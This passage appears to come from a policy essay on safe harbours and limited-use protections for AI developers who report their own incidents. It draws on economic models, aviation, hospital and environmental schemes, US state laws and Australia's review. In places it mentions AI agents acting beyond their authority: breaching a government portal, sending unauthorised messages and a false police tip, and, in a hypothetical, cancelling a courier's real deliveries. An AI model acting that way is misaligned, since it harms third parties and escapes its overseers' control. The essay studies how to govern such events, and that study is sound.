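Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how a government can reward people for reporting their own violations without encouraging more violations. A violator who stays quiet faces an expected penalty of *ps*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught and *s* is the full penalty. The government offers a smaller penalty, *r*, to anyone who reports, and doesn't investigate them. If *r* equals *ps*, or is very slightly less, violators do no worse by reporting, so they report. The expected penalty for breaking the rule stays essentially the same, so people have no new reason to break it.

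In an invented example, 30 of 100 developers have broken a safety rule, and the fine is $10 million. A regulator audits a fifth of the developers that have not reported, at $500,000 per audit, and an audit always reveals any violation. The expected penalty for a violator that stays silent is $2 million, so the regulator reduces the fine to that amount for any violator that reports.

| | No discount | $2 million fine for those who report |
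|---|---|---|
| Violations the regulator learns of | 6 | 30 |
| Audits | 20 | 14 |
| Cost of audits | $10 million | $7 million |
| Total fines | $60 million | $60 million |
| Average cost of a violation to the developer | $2 million | $2 million |

The regulator saves $3 million because it no longer needs to audit the 30 violators. It also learns about 24 violations it would have missed, which matters more if somebody can still repair the damage. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill may help people limit its effects.

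Processing reports can cost more than the scheme saves on audits. In the example, the regulator has to collect 30 fines instead of 6, so this happens if each fine costs more than $125,000 to process.

### When silence is still cheaper

A violator reports only if the penalty for reporting is no higher than the penalty it expects for staying quiet. Even if the regulator halved the fine for reporting from $10 million to $5 million, a violator that would pay only $2 million on average by staying quiet would not report. Kaplow and Shavell think real discounts are often too small to induce reporting.

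The scheme also fails if a developer knows it is unusually hard to catch. Suppose the only evidence of an event is in the developer's own logs, and the developer puts the chance of discovery at 2%. Silence then costs $200,000 on average, so the developer won't pay $2 million to report. The regulator could lower the reporting fine to $200,000 for everyone, but breaking the rule would then cost a tenth as much as before. The low chance of discovery is a serious problem for AI, since the victims Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions.

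A developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about, however much the government reduces the fine for reporting. Searching for incidents costs money, and a company has no reason to pay for a search if the fine for reporting equals the expected penalty for staying silent. A government that wants developers to search would have to reduce the fine further or require the search.

The model includes only the penalty set by the government, but a developer that reports an incident may also face lawsuits and lose customers. If a report would lead to $3 million in lawsuits and silence would cost $2 million, silence is cheaper even if the government waives the whole fine. Many protective schemes therefore restrict who may use a report, as well as reducing the penalty.

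The model supports reducing the penalty for people who report their own violations, but it does not generally support waiving the penalty entirely. If reporting removed the whole penalty, people who planned to report could break the rule without being punished.

### How five American schemes protect reporters

A safe harbour protects a person who reports in a specified way from some or all legal consequences. Limited-use protection is narrower. The recipient may use the report only for stated purposes, which usually exclude punishing the reporter, but can still act on evidence it obtains elsewhere. American law has examples of both.

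| Scheme | What it protects | Against whom | Main condition | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for suspicious activity reports | A bank and its staff, for reporting someone else | The customer and other private parties | The report concerns a possible violation of law | Government action against the bank |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | A pilot's report, and the pilot's licence | The aviation regulator | A report to NASA within ten days | Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations |
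| Patient-safety privilege | A hospital's safety reports and analysis | Litigants and most authorities | The hospital prepares them for a patient safety organisation | Medical records, and some evidence of crime |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | A company's report and its drafts | Regulators and litigants | The company reports without a subpoena | Evidence from other sources |
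| Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy | A company, from the punitive part of a fine | The agency | A report within 21 days of discovery, then a prompt repair | Serious harm and repeat violations |

The bank's immunity is broad. Congress enacted it in 1992 so that customers could not sue a bank for telling the authorities about them. Federal appeals courts have disagreed over whether the bank must have acted in good faith. But a bank reports other people's suspected crimes, and the immunity doesn't stop the government from penalising the bank for its own. This immunity is therefore a poor model for a developer that reports its own agent, though it would fit a cloud provider or an outside testing firm that reports a developer's agent and fears that the developer will sue.

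The aviation scheme covers people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew did not hear of it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over receiving the reports.

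NASA removes the pilot's name from the report and returns a dated slip that proves the pilot filed it. The FAA may not use the report to punish the pilot. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, the mistake was inadvertent, and it has found no violation by that pilot in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

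This scheme protects the person who made the mistake, so its closest equivalent in AI would protect the manager who left the filter off, rather than her company. The FAA has other schemes too. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes for aviation workers, including flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers.

Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can send accounts of mistakes to a patient safety organisation, which analyses them and gives advice. This material can be privileged, which means that litigants generally can't obtain it or use it in court. If a nurse silences the alarm on an infusion pump and the patient receives an overdose, the hospital's analysis of why she did so can be privileged. The chart recording the overdose is not, so the patient can still sue using the chart and witnesses. This separation would suit AI well, because a developer's logs would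 remain available as evidence while its explanation of the failure had some protection.

The law on cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022 bars federal, state and local authorities from taking enforcement action against a company based on information they obtain only through its report. The exception is where a regulator accepts the same report under its own rules. The law also keeps the report and its drafts out of evidence in court. A company that refuses to report loses much of this protection, because CISA can subpoena the information and pass it to prosecutors or regulators.

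The duty to report under that law begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and set a new target of May 2026. Even if CISA met that target, the rule would be too recent for anyone to tell whether the protections make companies more candid. An older law, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats, lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it. A lawyer would hesitate to tell a client to rely on a protection that can expire during the client's investigation.

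The Environmental Protection Agency's policy is the closest of the five to Kaplow and Shavell's discount. The agency can waive all of the punitive part of a fine if the company found the violation through its own systematic checks, and three-quarters if the company found it another way. The agency may still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule. A company normally has 60 days to correct the problem, and it can't use the policy again for a closely related violation at the same site within three years.

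### Evidence on the number of reports

NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation reports a year. This shows that people in aviation trust the scheme enough to use it, but not how many would have reported without legal protection.

In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, kept the reports confidential, and promised not to punish controllers for what they reported within 72 hours, except in cases of accidents or gross negligence. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Most of the new reports almost certainly covered events that controllers would previously have kept to themselves, since carelessness is very unlikely to have risen that much. The law also threatened to fine controllers who didn't report, so the increase can't be attributed to immunity alone.

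Legal protection has less effect when people don't realise that an event is reportable. Federal inspectors studied harm to hospital patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, in October 2008, around the time the first patient safety organisations opened. They found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events. Staff had not considered most of the others reportable. The OpenAI team that saw its agents' unauthorised messages in May 2026 may have made a similar mistake. There is no public evidence that fear of liability influenced the team, so immunity might not have changed what it did.

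None of these figures measures candour directly. If a regulator only counted reports, a thousand that all blamed "a configuration issue" would look like a success. A better test would compare a sample of reports with the underlying logs and record how often the reports omitted something important.

### Evidence on safety

Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings improved over the same period, and NASA's database can't separate these causes. It also can't show how common a given mistake is, because people choose whether to report. When reports of a particular mistake double, pilots may be making it more often, or a safety campaign may have reminded them to report it.

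The evidence from hospitals is mixed. By 2019 more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and about 80% of those said the organisation's feedback had helped prevent harmful events. Yet there was no obvious improvement over a decade of protected reporting. Federal inspectors found that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered some harm in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. The inspectors did not set out to test the legal privilege, and the 2018 figure might have been higher without it.

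Evidence from environmental regulation is more encouraging. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011) found that American companies that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better with the rules and improved their environmental performance. The result supports reduced penalties for self-reporting, although companies that volunteer may already be better managed or more willing to change than others.

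Legal protection can therefore provide the information needed to fix problems, but it does not ensure that anyone fixes them. The environmental policy requires a company to correct the problems it reports, and a similar condition would be sensible for AI.

### Confidentiality in California and New York

The exemption from public-records requests in California and New York may reassure a company worried about its trade secrets or reputation.

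Confidentiality helps much less with legal risk. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), an article on a site that tracks AI incidents, quotes the main provisions of the RAISE Act. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to report or makes a prohibited false statement. The confidentiality provision restricts public access to a report but doesn't prevent the attorney general from using it. The act creates no right for individuals to sue, but it doesn't block suits under other laws. If the shop in the earlier example sued for negligence, it could ask a court to order the developer to hand over its copy of the report.

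The public will see less than either group. From 2028 New York must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The state's publications are therefore unlikely to embarrass a developer, but it still has good reason to have a lawyer check every sentence of its own report.

California's SB 53 has the same weakness. The state's attorney general may receive developers' reports and is also the only official who can sue for penalties under the act. SB 53 does not provide for an independent recipient like NASA.

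Some proposals would go further. GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours for candid early reports, and Kolt and colleagues would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. That wording could mean that nobody may sue a developer for sending a report, or for the incident the report describes. The second reading would protect developers far more, so a legislature would have to specify which it means.

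Any legal protection would also have to specify which communications it covers. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that people often treat information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as the same thing, and that this can produce schemes poorly suited to their purpose. A developer could reasonably expect broad protection for a technical warning to its competitors. The case for protecting a legally required report of how the developer harmed someone is weaker, because regulators exist partly to act on such reports.

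### Australia's missing protection

Australia has considered protection for AI developers more directly than most countries but has not yet promised any. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the fourth recommendation of Australia's rapid review into the Medicare breach asks the government to explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, for example through protections "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". Piper Alderman notes that the recommendation also covers reports of vulnerabilities.

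In a letter of 12 October, a parliamentary committee had similarly advised limiting how the authorities could use information that a frontier AI company voluntarily discloses about unauthorised activity. The government's announcement of 10 November adopted the committee's ideas on mandatory notification, independent evaluation and security, but Piper Alderman points out that it did not mention this limited-use protection.

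CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the government accepted all of the review's recommendations, although accepting this one commits it only to explore options. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies are expected to receive some protection from penalties if they report on time. HeadTopics is a news aggregator and does not say who expects this, so the article is weak evidence of what the law will contain.

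If the committee's advice covers only voluntary disclosures, it may also work poorly alongside a mandatory reporting duty, because a report required by law is not voluntary. Unless the legislation extends the protection to required reports, a company could be protected when it chooses to report a minor near miss but not when it has to report a serious incident.

Australia has a precedent for combining a duty to report with legal protection. The Department of Home Affairs' *Appendix B Status of Horizon 1 Initiatives* lists a plan for a "no fault, no liability" duty on businesses to report ransomware attacks and payments, and marks the plan as delivered through the Cyber Security Act 2024.

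The lack of legal protection matters more because the review also recommends, in its eighth recommendation, that officials consider a criminal offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. A candid incident report largely describes which steps the company took and which it skipped. If the offence becomes law before the protection does, a developer's lawyers will have a strong reason to keep reports short.

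Bot Mutiny quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh, from the Guardian, in support of criminal liability. He argues that AI companies are so rich that it is almost impossible to fine them enough. Limited-use protection is compatible with his argument, because prosecutors could still bring a case using logs, witnesses and the victim's records, but not the report itself.

### Employees and outside researchers

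Legal protection for individuals matters partly because it makes silence riskier for the company. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, if an engineer can safely go to the authorities, the authorities are more likely to discover an unreported event, so the company has more to gain by reporting first.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for raising concerns with the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the employee at least monthly what they are doing about the concern. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and who reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk.

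An engineer who learned that a model had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip would probably not qualify, even if safety was her job, because the tip posed no risk of catastrophe. Laws that protect employees who report crimes or regulatory violations might not help either, because the company may have broken no law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 federal bill, would also cover security vulnerabilities in AI and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers. A legislature could cover incidents like those of 2026 by protecting any employee who reports a control incident to the designated agency.

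Outside researchers face a different risk. To check whether a model will submit forms without permission, a researcher may have to break the developer's terms of use. The developer could then close her account or sue her. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers promise not to do either to researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

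Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not bind private companies, and it is unclear how far it covers research on deception rather than security flaws. It also does not allow a researcher to break into a third party's system to confirm that an agent had been there. A safe harbour for AI research should keep that limit, because otherwise it would protect the kind of intrusion it was meant to expose.

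### Does immunity shield negligence?

Critics can object that a developer could save money by neglecting its safeguards, then file a frank report after an agent escapes and pay nothing. The harmed organisation might then lose its clearest evidence against the developer. If reports are also confidential, customers would keep buying from a developer they would otherwise have avoided.

Supporters can answer that a developer should be able to lose its protection, as happens under existing schemes. A pilot who waits 11 days to report gets no waiver from the FAA, and a company that repeats a violation at the same site can't use the environmental policy. A developer that hides logs or gives a false date should lose all protection, because it has not provided the candour that the protection was meant to encourage.

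This deals well with the worst cases, but each exception makes the protection less certain. If a developer loses its immunity for "negligence", its lawyers will assume that a prosecutor could describe almost any mistake that way, and will write a guarded report. A higher standard such as recklessness, which requires that someone knew of a serious risk and ignored it, leaves less room for argument. The manager who left the filter off might have been reckless, but an engineer who didn't notice that an update had disabled it probably was not.

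Repetition needs an equally careful definition. A developer that runs millions of tests will see many similar events, so a second event alone shouldn't end its protection. It makes more sense to withdraw protection when the developer promised a repair after the first event and didn't make it.

The strongest answer to the critics is to exclude compensation claims from the legal protection. If the harmed shop can still use the logs to recover its losses, a careless developer may have to pay even when the government imposes no fine. This also brings the protection closer to Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which the person who reports still pays.

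Protection can also attract worthless reports. Pilots often file with NASA to protect themselves in case the FAA later learns of a mistake. NASA can handle these reports because its analysts read every one and choose which to study closely. An AI agency that offered immunity without paying for analysts would have the same problem as bank regulators, who receive more reports than anyone can use.

### A sample clause

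A clause that combined these ideas might read as follows.

1. This clause protects a developer that reports a control incident or near miss to the designated agency within ten days after any employee first had reason to believe that it happened. The developer must also warn every affected party it can identify without delay.
2. No public body may use the report to penalise the developer for the event, and no party may use the report as evidence in a civil case.
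3. This clause does not protect logs, messages or other records that the developer did not create for the report. It does not limit orders to stop or repair a system, or anyone's right to compensation.
4. The developer loses this protection if it knowingly omits or falsifies an important fact, destroys records, caused the event recklessly, or failed to make a repair that it promised after an earlier event with the same cause. This clause does not apply if the event killed or seriously injured anyone.
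5. If the developer reports late, but before any outsider discovers the event and without losing protection under paragraph 4, the penalty may not exceed one-tenth of the maximum.

The last paragraph is there because a strict deadline can discourage late reports. Without that paragraph, a developer that discovers on the eleventh day that it should have reported would face the full penalty if it came forward, and might decide to say nothing.

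Suppose an agent under test logs in to a courier company's real scheduling system on 3 February and cancels some deliveries. On 2 March an engineer reads the transcript and writes in a team chat, "I think this was a live site." Her manager asks her to leave it for the next safety review. On 6 April the reviewers decide that the event is reportable, and the developer tells the agency and the courier on 9 April.

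The period began on 2 March, when the engineer had reason to believe that the event had happened, so it ended on 12 March and the report was 28 days late. If the clause had started the period at the company's formal decision, the same report would have arrived a week before the deadline. New York's law avoids part of this problem. Bot Mutiny quotes it as starting the period when the developer either determines that an incident occurred or learns facts that establish a reasonable belief that one did.

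Assume again that the full penalty is $10 million and that the chance of discovery is one in five.

| What the developer does | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Reports by 12 March | None |
| Reports on 9 April and admits that an engineer raised it on 2 March | Up to $1 million |
| Reports on 9 April and knowingly gives 6 April as the date of discovery | None if the lie succeeds, up to $10 million if it fails |
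| Never reports | $2 million on average |

With these numbers, the fifth paragraph works because an honest late report costs the developer less than silence. Silence would cost less if the chance of discovery fell below one in ten. Lying about the date would also cost less than an honest report if the chance of anyone finding the engineer's message were below one in ten. The fifth paragraph therefore depends on rules that make developers keep their records and on rules that protect the engineer if she goes to the agency herself.

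OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal would also have failed the ten-day test. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, so the period would have ended by 22 August, at least 19 days before the email. If Australian law had imposed a penalty, OpenAI could probably have claimed the reduced one, because no outsider is known to have discovered the breach by then.

The manager's decision to wait is harder to judge. If she thought the engineer was probably mistaken, the report was merely late. If she knew the agent had reached a live site and hoped the review would overlook it, the developer might lose all its protection by leaving that out of the report. The chat messages may not show what she was thinking, and the developer would have to decide what to write about her before knowing how the agency would interpret it.
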